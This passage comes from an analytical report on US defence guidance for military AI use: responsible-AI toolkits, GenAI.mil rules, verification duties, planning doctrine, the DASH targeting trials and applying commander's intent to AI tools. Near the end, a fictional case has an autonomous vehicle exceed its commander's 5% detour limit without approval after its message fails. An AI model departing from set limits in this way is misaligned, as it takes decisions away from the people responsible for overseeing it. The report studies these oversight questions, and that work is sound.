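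In the deployment stage, CDAO asks how a team ensures that end users understand the system's functions, limits and errors, and know how to report or fix errors. It then tells the team to "Evaluate whether the training was successful", without naming a measure. For the brigade's planning tool, one team could submit an attendance sheet and a survey showing that nine in ten officers found the class useful. Another could report that the class cut over-reliance from 70% to 20% in an exercise with planted errors. Either answer would fit the instruction, but only the second would give a commander a reason to rely on the staff's checking.

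The next instruction in that list is to find further ways "to increase adoption and successful use". If the team measured this by how often users accepted the tool's advice, officer A would look like the better graduate. The preceding item, on operational testing, covers whether the system works in the field on the hardware it will run on. A tool could pass that test while its users accepted most of its mistakes. The same stage includes a question about testing people's comprehension, but it concerns the dashboards senior leaders use to track the project. A similar question about a targeting officer's screen would come much closer to testing judgment.

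In the use stage, CDAO tells teams to monitor "human degradation/deskilling, error, and misuse" and to set up procedures for dealing with them. To do this properly, a unit would need to know how well its staff planned before the tool arrived. It could then have officers prepare one plan by hand every few months and compare their errors with that baseline. Of all SHIELD's questions, this one gives the most weight to the user's skill, because it covers the possibility that the skill declines even while the tool keeps working.

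SHIELD is better at specifying who answers its questions than what follows a bad answer. CDAO describes the toolkit as a self-evaluation resource, and a team that finishes can export its answers as a file, but nothing in that process stops a project whose users fail. The first version was meant for builders, though. CDAO called it a minimum viable product and planned to add operational guidance later, along with a guidebook for "red-teaming" human-machine teams, which means deliberately trying to make people and their tools fail together. The test with planted errors would fit naturally in that guidebook.

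CDAO added a version for generative AI on 11 December 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a set of assessments and tools for "GenAI project leaders" that put an earlier memorandum on the risks of generative AI into practice. A captain who uses a chatbot to draft a course of action is not leading a project, so the toolkit was not designed for them. The project leader could pass on the assessment's findings, but the captain would need them in a different form, such as a list of the mistakes the chatbot makes in planning.

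### The memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the department, which had begun to call itself the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs the whole department to become an "AI-first" force, but does not mention the five principles, the 2022 strategy or the toolkits.

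It does have a paragraph on responsible AI, under a heading that promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". That paragraph contains four orders or demands:

- The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity.
- Models must be free of suppliers' usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications".
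- The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
- CDAO must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

The 2020 principles made personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI, while the 2026 paragraph is mainly about the product and its supplier. A benchmark for objectivity would test the model's answers, so a model could score well even if officers accept the answers it gets wrong.

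The "any lawful use" clause removes limits that a company might set, an issue central to the department's dispute with Anthropic. It does not change the user's legal duties, since military personnel already had to use AI lawfully. But a user can act lawfully and still rely on AI too much. A staff that copies an invented phase line into an order has probably broken no law, and neither has officer A in accepting 14 wrong recommendations in an exercise. Commanders now decide on uses that a supplier's policy once ruled out, so their judgment matters more.

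Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy lists responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to be eliminated. The memorandum's own list is narrower, covering data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and other policies that hold up experiments and fielding. Responsible AI has a separate paragraph. For users, the inclusion of testing matters more, because the trial that separates officer A from officer B is a form of test and evaluation. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute, so it could waive a department rule requiring such trials. SHIELD is voluntary, so skipping it would not need a waiver.

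The strategy also requires CDAO to develop metrics for how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. These metrics will largely determine which projects keep their funding. Usage resembles the acceptance rate in the example because it would be higher for a staff that runs every decision through the tool, whether or not the staff catches the tool's errors. The mission metric could correct for this if it included the harm from wrong recommendations that people accepted, but the memorandum leaves CDAO to define it.

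The demand for new models may cause more trouble for justified confidence. The memorandum calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Each time a model is replaced, the evidence users had about the old one becomes less useful for judging the new one. If the new model is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, officers who keep their habits will reject too much good advice. If it makes fewer but different mistakes, they may look for the wrong ones. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a weapon's software changes, and users of a planning tool that changes every few months would need something similar. Hegseth accepted this kind of risk in general terms, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

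The memorandum's order to review the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI could help, because more staffs will use these tools in front of evaluators. An evaluator could plant 20 errors among the tool's recommendations with little extra effort. The order also puts pressure on commanders who have good reasons to leave AI out of a task, although it puts at risk the funding of whole exercises, not that of a brigade that writes one product by hand.

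### Whether the toolkits survive

The January memorandum did not withdraw the toolkits or order anyone to use them. The Responsible AI Toolkit was still part of the Pentagon's plans in September 2025, when Johnson (2025) listed it beside an "Assurance Portal" in keynote slides on the department's work to show that its AI can be trusted. The toolkit's landing page refers to the "DoW AI Ethical Principles", so CDAO must have revised the page after the department began using its new name that month. The page also promises continuous updates.

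This shows that the toolkit remained available and that the principles kept their standing for a time under the new name, but not how many teams complete the assessment. The order to align existing guidance makes CDAO responsible for revising its own toolkit, which it could do by changing a few words or by dropping whole questions. The 2022 strategy still appears in places, such as the Department of the Air Force's web page of AI strategy documents, but a listing does not oblige a programme to do anything.

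In June 2026 the word "responsible" returned in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11, which promises "responsible use" and clear lines of accountability. Accountability determines who answers for a bad decision after it happens. Neither the 2022 strategy nor SHIELD sets a limit on how often a user may accept wrong advice, so a trainer who wants to prevent bad decisions still has to borrow that measure from researchers.

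## What are service members told about using generative AI?

The Pentagon wrote its responsible AI toolkits for people who run projects. Ordinary users get much shorter instructions through service memoranda, messages to the force and online courses. Most of these encourage people to use generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request), hold them responsible for the result, and give them a general duty to check it.

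Many of these users work on GenAI.mil, the department's website for using commercial chatbots. Hegseth announced it on 9 December 2025 for all military personnel, civilians and contractors. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) quotes him as wanting AI "in your battle rhythm every single day", meaning a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings and reports. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the site had 1.1 million users by February 2026. It had more than two million in a single week that September, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). About three million people are eligible to use it.

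### What users may enter

The clearest rules concern data. The Pentagon's interim guidance of October 2023 barred staff from entering classified or controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that is not classified) into public chatbots, according to a spokesperson's summary in DefenseScoop. The Pentagon relaxed that rule with GenAI.mil, a government service cleared for controlled unclassified information.

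The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message to the force issued on 21 January, allows Marines, civilians and contractors to use GenAI.mil on government equipment but bars them from entering classified, health or personally identifiable information. A week later the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, gave all its organisations until 30 April to move to GenAI.mil, with the same ban on personal and health data, according to Edwards's *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (2026). Edwards mentions no duty to check the output. The Air Force and Space Force had also adopted the site by February.

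The rule on personal data did not last the year. Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a page on a help site for Marine administrators, lists 36 categories of personal information that GenAI.mil could process as of 29 November 2026, including Social Security numbers. Health records and classified material are still prohibited, so the brigade's staff could use GenAI.mil to practise planning with unclassified material but not to plan a secret operation. Future versions may run on classified networks.

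Trainers can teach these rules, and inspectors can check whether they are followed. Uploading a medical record, for example, is a visible act that is never permitted, and Semper Admin warns of administrative or disciplinary action. The duty to check AI output is much less definite.

### Distrust and verify

The U.S. Army's main text for users is the *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, a memorandum that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed on 27 June 2024. It applies to Army headquarters, commands, the National Guard and the Reserve. Soldiers are not "inherently responsible" for what a tool produces, but they are responsible for products and decisions they make with its help. For example, a captain who copies a phase line invented by a chatbot into an order is responsible for the error. Users "should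 distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

The Marine Corps adopted the same sentence on 4 December 2024 in *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers its whole force. Breaking Defense (2025) reported this as a mandate, although "should" in such documents usually marks a recommendation. The January 2026 message is firmer, making all personnel "responsible for critically evaluating and verifying" anything from GenAI.mil before official use and holding the user accountable for the product.

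Semper Admin's *Practical SI Use for Marines* gives the fullest instructions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use in place of AI. The page only explains orders and has no authority of its own.

| Text | Instruction | Check against what | How thoroughly | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Army, June 2024 | Distrust and verify | Not specified | All outputs; no method | Before use | User should label the document |
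| U.S. Marine Corps, December 2024 | Distrust and verify | Not specified | All outputs; no method | Before use | User is responsible for labelling the document |
| U.S. Marine Corps, January 2026 | Critically evaluate and verify | Not specified | Any output; no method | Before official use | Not specified |
| Semper Admin, help page | Verify facts, citations and numbers | Authoritative sources and the user's own knowledge | Every one | Before official use | No formal note needed on written products |

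None of the four texts sets aside time for the check. Suppose each of the brigade's three plans contains 40 facts that an officer could look up in 45 seconds each. Checking them all would take half an hour per plan, but the staff has ten minutes, enough for 13 facts. To meet its deadline, it would have to break Semper Admin's rule and leave two-thirds of the facts unchecked.

Semper Admin advises Marines to use conventional methods when a task is high-stakes and urgent and they have no capacity to verify the AI's output. Following that advice, the brigade's officers would write the plans by hand, as the 3rd Mobile Brigade's officers did. The Army and Marine Corps memoranda contain no such condition, and both discourage commands from banning the tools.

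To choose its 13 facts well, the staff needs to know which errors the tool makes most often and which would do the most damage. "Distrust" does not help with this choice either, because an officer who distrusts everything in a plan equally has no reason to measure a route before checking a unit's name.

The Marine Corps' rules on labelling also conflict. Its general memorandum, like the Army's, tells users to label any document that AI helped to write and to use their best judgment on whether to add a citation. The Semper Admin help page tells Marines that written products need no formal annotation. It bases this on a 2024 message about the ethical use of AI in the Corps' communications work.

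Even a correct label records only that someone used AI, not what they checked. The U.S. Army's memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (August 2025) requires the owners of AI systems, rather than their users, to keep prompts and outputs as official records. These logs would be better evidence than a label, although they would not show an officer measuring a route on the map. An evaluator could compare the logged draft with the order the staff issued and count how many of the tool's errors remained. That would give a rough measure of over-reliance without planting errors, but someone would still have to find the errors in the draft.

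### Forty-five minutes of training

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), a message dated 8 May, requires all active and reserve Marines to finish an online AI course of about 45 minutes by 31 December. Marines take the course once, and new Marines have 12 months after entry-level training to complete it. It covers key concepts, practical applications and how AI can support decisions, and it emphasizes awareness rather than technical expertise. Much of it consists of interview-style segments with experts, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026).

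The course includes practical work with a chatbot, but the message mentions no test. The Corps records completion in each Marine's training record, and Semper Admin's *Basic AI Course (Mandatory)* describes this tracking as "for compliance, not credit". The message's goal is for Marines to have an "intrinsic motivation" to keep experimenting with AI while taking account of risk, and so to work faster. A Marine could meet that goal without ever having caught a chatbot's mistake. The Corps plans intermediate and advanced courses for fiscal year 2027.

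The other services' lists of compulsory training include less about AI. Under the Army's August 2025 memorandum, personnel must take annual courses in subjects such as operations security and records management. They also "must develop awareness" of responsible AI use, but the memorandum lists no course on it. The U.S. Navy required all sailors to train in six topics in the 2026 fiscal year, including cyber awareness and suicide prevention but not AI. The Pentagon offers free live and on-demand training sessions for GenAI.mil, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Department of Defense announced at the launch that these would "build confidence in using AI". They might also teach users when confidence is misplaced, but attendance is optional.

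Long compulsory courses would conflict with Hegseth's wider policy of cutting mandatory training, which he ordered on 30 September 2025 in the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025). Congress has added one requirement in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), which gives the Pentagon until 18 December 2026 to cover AI in its cybersecurity training. That requirement concerns security threats, not the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, such as travel times.

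The Department of the Navy rewards speed more directly. In March 2026 it asked sailors, Marines and civilians to compete on the gains they made with AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*. The challenge will honour those with the "greatest measurable time savings", according to a memorandum quoted by the defence association AFCEA. Checking AI output takes time, so a staff that skips it will appear to save more, unless the judges also count errors.

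### The AI for National Security Curriculum

In NSPM-11, the White House gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "develop and implement" a broader course, the AI for National Security Curriculum. It is meant to train relevant personnel to use AI according to the guidance that applies to them, and to keep them informed about what the latest systems can and cannot do. Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no sign that officials had released it.

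That is weak evidence that the curriculum does not exist, because the department now publishes less about its AI work. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office, formerly CDAO, has become the Super Intelligence Office and that its redesigned website no longer lists most of its leaders. Spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. Officials could be teaching the curriculum on internal networks. If the curriculum trains people to follow existing guidance, its writers will have to decide what "verify" means for an analyst, a planner and a clerk, or leave that to each instructor.

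### Short guidance or specific limits

The case for short, general guidance is that the tools change quickly and their users differ widely. GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini and later added Grok and ChatGPT. The Marine Corps' ban on personal data was out of date within ten months, though its duty to verify still applied. GenAI.mil's users include officials who prepare reports for Congress and an infantry corporal who said in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) that he had used it to write his company's standing procedures. A rule detailed enough for an artillery plan would be excessive for an award citation. Semper Admin adds that Marines who experiment "learn faster than those who wait for prescriptive guidance".

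In December 2025, the first users of GenAI.mil told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had released no comprehensive guide or formal training for the site, beyond a ban on uploading personal data. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use it until someone provided "a very specific left and right", meaning clear limits on how and for which tasks to use it. He may have been rejecting good help, which suggests that vague guidance can lead to under-reliance as well as over-reliance. A defense official pointed to a default setting that let the chatbot draw on stored web pages. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy" and said that average users would not know to look for it. Users would not learn about the setting from an instruction to verify the chatbot's output. A Google representative responded with a document on how the company curates the stored pages.

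Service members also asked whether they could use AI to assess the risks of a rifle range or the weather for a drone flight, and who would be to blame if an error hurt someone. The memoranda hold the user responsible for the product, so a sergeant would be accountable for the range assessment, but they don't specify whether AI may be used for either task.

Some offices have issued AI rules for a single kind of work. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19* (2025) limits how public affairs staff may use AI and requires people to verify that official information is suitable for release. The National Guard Bureau issued its own memorandum for public affairs in July 2026, according to NGAUS's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs*. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes how the Army's doctrine writers use generative AI. They work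 to a stricter standard than the Army's general one. According to a statement quoted by the DefenseScoop reporter Lawrence, "humans will review every line" of a model's output for accuracy, which works only if the reviewers "know their business".

These examples weaken the argument that specific guidance goes out of date as tools change. Instructions for a particular chatbot's settings do, but what needs checking depends more on what is being produced than on the tool. A brigade could put its checks for AI-drafted plans on one card, which would stay valid if the brigade switched from Gemini to Grok. Staff would check travel times against the map, unit names against the task organisation (the list of which units serve under whom), and phase lines against the order from division.

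## Has planning doctrine changed for AI-drafted estimates and plans?

Planning doctrine has changed little for AI so far. NATO's June 2026 planning manual has a few lines on AI in an annex about future planning. Officers who tried AI in a US brigade headquarters that spring were still urging the Army to add a chapter on it to its own manual. The services' general memoranda tell users to verify AI output, whether the output is an award citation or a plan of attack. Whether planning needs its own rules depends largely on what staffs learn from doing the planning themselves.

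### Where a staff forms its judgment

The U.S. Army's current planning manual, Field Manual 5-0, sets out the same seven planning steps as the Army's 1997 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*.

| Step | What the staff does | What people should learn by doing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the mission | Reads the order from above, divides the available time and warns the units below | How much planning there is time for |
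| 2. Analyse the mission | Lists tasks, limits, assumptions and risks; each section updates its estimate, a running assessment of its own field, such as supply or the enemy | What the problem is and which facts matter most |
| 3. Develop courses of action | Drafts several plans that differ in more than detail | What is decisive, and what risk each plan takes |
| 4. Wargame them | Plays each plan out, move by move, against the enemy's likely responses | Where each plan fails |
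| 5. Compare them | Weighs the plans against the commander's criteria | What each advantage costs |
| 6. Decide | Recommends a plan, which the commander accepts, alters or rejects | Which risk to accept |
| 7. Write the order | Turns the decision into instructions | Little that is new |

Staff officers form most of their judgment in steps two to five of planning. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, an Army office that collects units' experience, warns that errors made early become "increasingly problematic as planning continues".

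NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) includes a worked example of the thinking in step two. For each factor, planners fill in three columns with a fact, what it implies, and what to do about it. In the example, the seaports in the area can handle little traffic, so a large, heavy force cannot arrive quickly. Planners should therefore send troops ahead to expand the ports and look for alternatives. A language model could fill in all three columns in seconds, perhaps correctly. But an officer who had worked out the implication would also know that the conclusion no longer holds if the force becomes lighter or has an extra month. That knowledge is most useful when the situation changes after the order has gone out.

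NATO describes a wargame as an activity in which "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". In each cycle, the staff plays out an action, a reaction and a counter-action, then discusses the result and records new risks, likely casualties and points where the commander will have to decide. Instructors at the Army's staff college have tried language models at this step to add speed, depth and rigour, according to Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026). The staff still has to react to unexpected moves if the model plays only the enemy, but it makes none of the decisions if the model plays both sides and produces a list of risks.

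### What the manuals contain

Joint Publication 5-0 is the main US manual for planning operations that combine several services. *The Joint Forces Operations & Doctrine SMARTbook*, a commercial guide for officers from The Lightning Press, draws on the December 2020 edition, which came out almost two years before ChatGPT. A newer edition may exist, but the Joint Staff keeps its full list of publications behind a military login. The Marine Corps' planning manual, MCWP 5-10, also has a 2020 edition. Its six-step process begins with "problem framing", which is close to the Army's mission analysis.

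The Army brought back Field Manual 5-0 as a dedicated planning manual in 2022, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, and issued another edition in 2024. Three captains of the 3rd Mobile Brigade wrote for the Modern War Institute in 2026 that they expected the manual to "eventually require a chapter on AI-enabled staff processes", and asked the Army not to wait ten years to write one.

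The U.S. Air Force addresses AI separately from its planning doctrine, in Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. A doctrine note sets out ideas on a new subject, which the service may later add to a full publication. The current version of *Air Force Doctrine Publication 5-0, Planning* (2025) dates from January 2025, so the note has not yet led to a new edition.

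NATO's manual is the newest of these, and its lines on AI are in an annex called "Future planning considerations". According to the annex, commanders should rely on their planners to consider "the degree, areas, and focus of artificial intelligence and machine learning" in decisions that draw on data. This line appears twice, under information and under strategic communications, and a line on targeting mentions AI support tools. A planner could read these lines to mean that the staff should decide how much AI to use. They include no guidance on checking a course of action that a model has drafted.

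The annex on wargaming is more useful, although it covers an older kind of software: the mathematical models and simulations that staffs have long used to estimate how a plan will turn out. NATO warns that these models "simplify reality", that their results depend on the quality of the initial data, and that a staff should treat the results as only one factor among several. A planner could apply the same rule to a chatbot's table of strengths and weaknesses.

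Even these manuals leave the choice to the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* describes joint doctrine as "official advice", and NATO calls its planning policy "prescriptive" but its doctrine only "descriptive". A commander could therefore have AI draft every estimate, or ban the practice, without breaking any rule in the doctrine.

Handbooks and lessons-learned papers have even less authority, though they often contain more practical detail. The U.S. Army's *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, a paper on two of the military's own chatbots, advises that a subject-matter expert should always validate their answers. This is more specific than "distrust and verify" because it rules out a check by an officer without that expertise. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Commander and Staff Guide to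 Data Literacy* covers the more general skill of using data in decisions. For NATO forces, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) explain to commanders what AI can do and what risks it brings in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*. The handbook is guidance, not doctrine, and is published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a multinational body that advises on air power.

Much of the argument about individual planning steps appears in studies and journal articles. These have no official force, so a brigade staff can borrow from them, but an evaluator cannot fault it for ignoring them. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture* (Pfaff and Hickey 2025), an Army War College study, examines how AI could speed up the drafting of courses of action in joint planning.

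### Trials of AI-made plans

The Air Force has run the best-known trials, a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, companies and Air Force programmers spent two weeks building small software tools alongside the operators who would use them, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

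The second and third experiments compared AI tools with people. In DASH-2, each side received a list of targets and available aircraft and weapons, and had to produce detailed plans of attack. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the DASH-2 times, which Breaking Defense (2025) published. The DASH-3 figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, where a "viable" option is one that would work and is tactically valid.

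| Experiment | People using traditional methods | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable | Under one minute; 97% of options viable for the best tools |

The DASH-2 tools were about 400 times as fast per option as the people, but Claude added that some of the AI-made plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts this caution with an Air Force press release from days earlier, in which a colonel said the experiment "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". The Royal Australian Air Force's summary, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, calls the AI's recommendations "comparably accurate". Both descriptions could be true, because a tool can be as accurate as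 people and still often be wrong if people also produce many plans that would fail.

By DASH-3, the best tools were far ahead of people on this measure. The comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. Still, the 48% figure for people is low enough to weaken any argument that planning by hand is safe. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told the Air Force that his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with the subtle errors that planning algorithms had made in other recent Air Force tests.

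Plans from an AI tool with a 97% viability rate still need checking. If flaws occur independently, about a quarter of ten-option sets will contain at least one unworkable plan. A flawed plan does no harm unless the staff picks it, and the viability rate does not measure how well people choose.

The number of options may be a bigger problem than their quality. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need more than 16 hours to read one tool's solutions. So software has to choose which few a person sees, and it thereby takes over much of step five, the comparison.

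The DASH-2 task also started late in the planning process, at step three, with the targets, aircraft and weapons already settled. A brigade that has to stop an enemy advance must first work out what the problem is, and a high score at matching aircraft to targets is weak evidence that a tool can do that.

The trial at Fort Polk covered more of the process. The captains report that their staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each and sent the battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving the mission. The staff used AI to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, draft the mission analysis and keep the later documents consistent. For the main order, the plans officer talked through the operation at a map for 20 minutes while a tool transcribed it. Within 30 minutes, another tool turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format. The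 captains' account has no comparison group and covers only one brigade, working on an unclassified network that was not under attack.

Students at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College used a language model in planning teams, and War on the Rocks reported that they used it more for subjects outside their expertise. That is sensible because they needed the most help with those subjects, but they were also least able to notice invented facts about them. A planning team includes specialists in intelligence, logistics and communications so that someone knows each field. If the intelligence officer asks the chatbot, not the logistics officer, about fuel, the team loses the specialist's check on the answer.

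### Does an AI draft need new steps?

Some writers see no need for a new process. The article reposted under the Spanish title *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación* argues for keeping the Army's seven steps and using AI to speed them up. Staffs often lack the time to complete the steps properly, so they examine too few of the moves open to each side. This view fits the current manuals. Section chiefs already review junior officers' drafts, staffs already test every plan in a wargame, and the commander approves the plan regardless of who drafted it. The DASH-3 figures suggest that a staff that drafted everything itself could end up with worse options and less time to choose among them.

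A captain who drafts a plan understands it well enough to explain at the briefing why the reserve waits behind the ridge, and to say six hours later whether that reason still holds. A model can also give reasons for a plan it drafts, but no one in the headquarters has that understanding until someone on the staff has read, tested and remembered those reasons. The steps in the manuals were written for staffs that gained this understanding while planning, so they include no separate check that anyone has it.

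*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a 2025 journal article, calls for changes to doctrine and training, partly because of the risk of over-reliance on courses of action from tools such as COA-GPT. It compares this risk to Robert McNamara's use of "body counts" in the Vietnam War, when a number that was easy to collect was used in place of an understanding of how the war was going.

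Planning by hand also involves more people. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning draws on many planners with different expertise, who act as checks on one another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a 20-person targeting team using Maven matched what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. Most of the 2,000 probably did routine work, but some could have noticed a wrong entry.

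The disagreement is over whether officers understand a plan as well after correcting a draft as after writing one. The DASH figures on speed and viability cannot settle this because they do not measure the planners' understanding. An exercise could test it by giving two staffs the same mission and having one plan by hand while the other corrected AI drafts. Once the operation was under way, an umpire would declare a bridge destroyed, switch off the network and ask each staff for a new plan. If the staff that had used AI replanned as quickly and as well as the other, existing doctrine would probably be enough. If it could not produce a new plan, or had to redo its whole analysis, the manuals would need to explain how a staff can maintain its understanding when AI drafts the plan.

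Until someone runs such a test, it seems justified to make a small change and have people write down their own view before they open the AI's draft. NATO already has staffs prepare the commander's selection criteria before a wargame, which makes it harder for a model's ranking to influence those criteria. The Fort Polk staff followed the same order when the plans officer spoke before the software wrote. It did not do so in mission analysis, where the operations officer walked into the briefing with an AI-drafted product instead of what the captains call "a folder of marked-up notes". They count that as progress, and it saved time, but an officer making those notes would have had to read the division's order closely.

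A manual could require each section to write its three most important deductions by hand before reading the draft. In the imagined brigade with 45 minutes left, this might take five minutes. The staff could then compare the draft with its own deductions, and an observer could see whether it had done the work. The requirement would be hardest to meet when time is shortest, which is also when a commander is most likely to skip it.

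The Joint Staff now has a faster way to make such a change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for writing doctrine, *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), set up a 300-day process for revising a publication and a 100-day process for changing one. A change begun when the manual came out on 13 November 2025 could have been ready by late February 2026, before the brigade went to Fort Polk. The manual also introduced a "futures chapter". NATO put its lines on AI in a similar place, an annex on future planning. If guidance on AI drafts goes into a futures chapter, staffs may take it as advice for later, although some already plan with AI drafts.

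## Can commander's intent govern what is left to an AI tool?

Commander's intent can give an AI tool its purpose, but a commander has to add written limits that a trained officer would not need. A staff that asks a model for a plan leaves many small choices to the model, such as which reports to use and which options to drop, and nobody can list them all in advance. Armies have long handled the same problem with people through mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how.

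### How intent lets a subordinate leave the plan

The U.S. Army's doctrine on command and control, *Mission Command* (2019), traces mission command to nineteenth-century Prussia. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was certain beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. The Army now lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

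The commander personally writes the intent, which describes the purpose and end state in no more than a short paragraph. Soldiers two levels below should be able to remember it. Mission orders then specify the result each unit must achieve, but not the method.

Commander's intent matters most when the plan no longer fits the situation. Disciplined initiative means following the plan until that point, then acting to achieve the intent and reporting when possible. A subordinate who has time should contact the commander first. One who cannot reach the commander, or who would miss a brief opportunity by waiting, must depart from the orders. A subordinate who is unsure whether to ask or act should act, provided the action stays within the intent. In July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. The plan was useless, but its purpose of shielding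 the coming beach landing still held, and small groups attacked whatever German or Italian forces they found.

A commander who delegates hands over authority, the right to decide, but keeps the responsibility. The subordinate answers to the commander for the use of that authority, and the commander answers for everything the subordinate does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on giving tasks to AI agents (software that plans and carries out a series of steps to reach a goal), defines delegation more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. Army doctrine does not let a commander transfer responsibility even to a colonel, so an officer cannot apply that definition to a tool.

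### The proposal to command AI tools

The mildest version of the proposal is advice on working habits. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (From the Green Notebook, 2025) tells staff officers to treat a planning AI like "a junior staff officer, NCO [sergeant or corporal], or a trusted co-worker". That means correcting its drafts over several rounds rather than expecting a finished plan from one prompt.

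Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). He argues that the Pentagon should organise AI agents into units under human commanders, who would give them intent and own every risk. Each pilot unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the agents, and agents would do the rest of the work. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber work and would not use physical force. His evidence comes from a hobby project in a Maryland basement, where dozens of his agents look for underpriced computer hardware. He admits that "nobody audits me but me" and that his agents' failures cost him only money.

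*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional case to show what an order to a machine might look like. A commander sends an autonomous vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, puts concealment before speed, and tells the vehicle to report any unusual risk of detection. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour, which the commander approves afterwards.

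A lieutenant who did the same would have followed Army doctrine. But the order did not cover a lost connection, and the commander should decide beforehand whether a machine will go ahead or wait in that case. The vehicle does not exist, so the story shows only how such a system might behave.

### Which principles carry over?

Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, started from the opposite premise, that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" use. He still rated how far each principle could apply to machines, and Hepworth and colleagues used their story to revise most of his ratings.

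| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the form of confidence in how the machine functions |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

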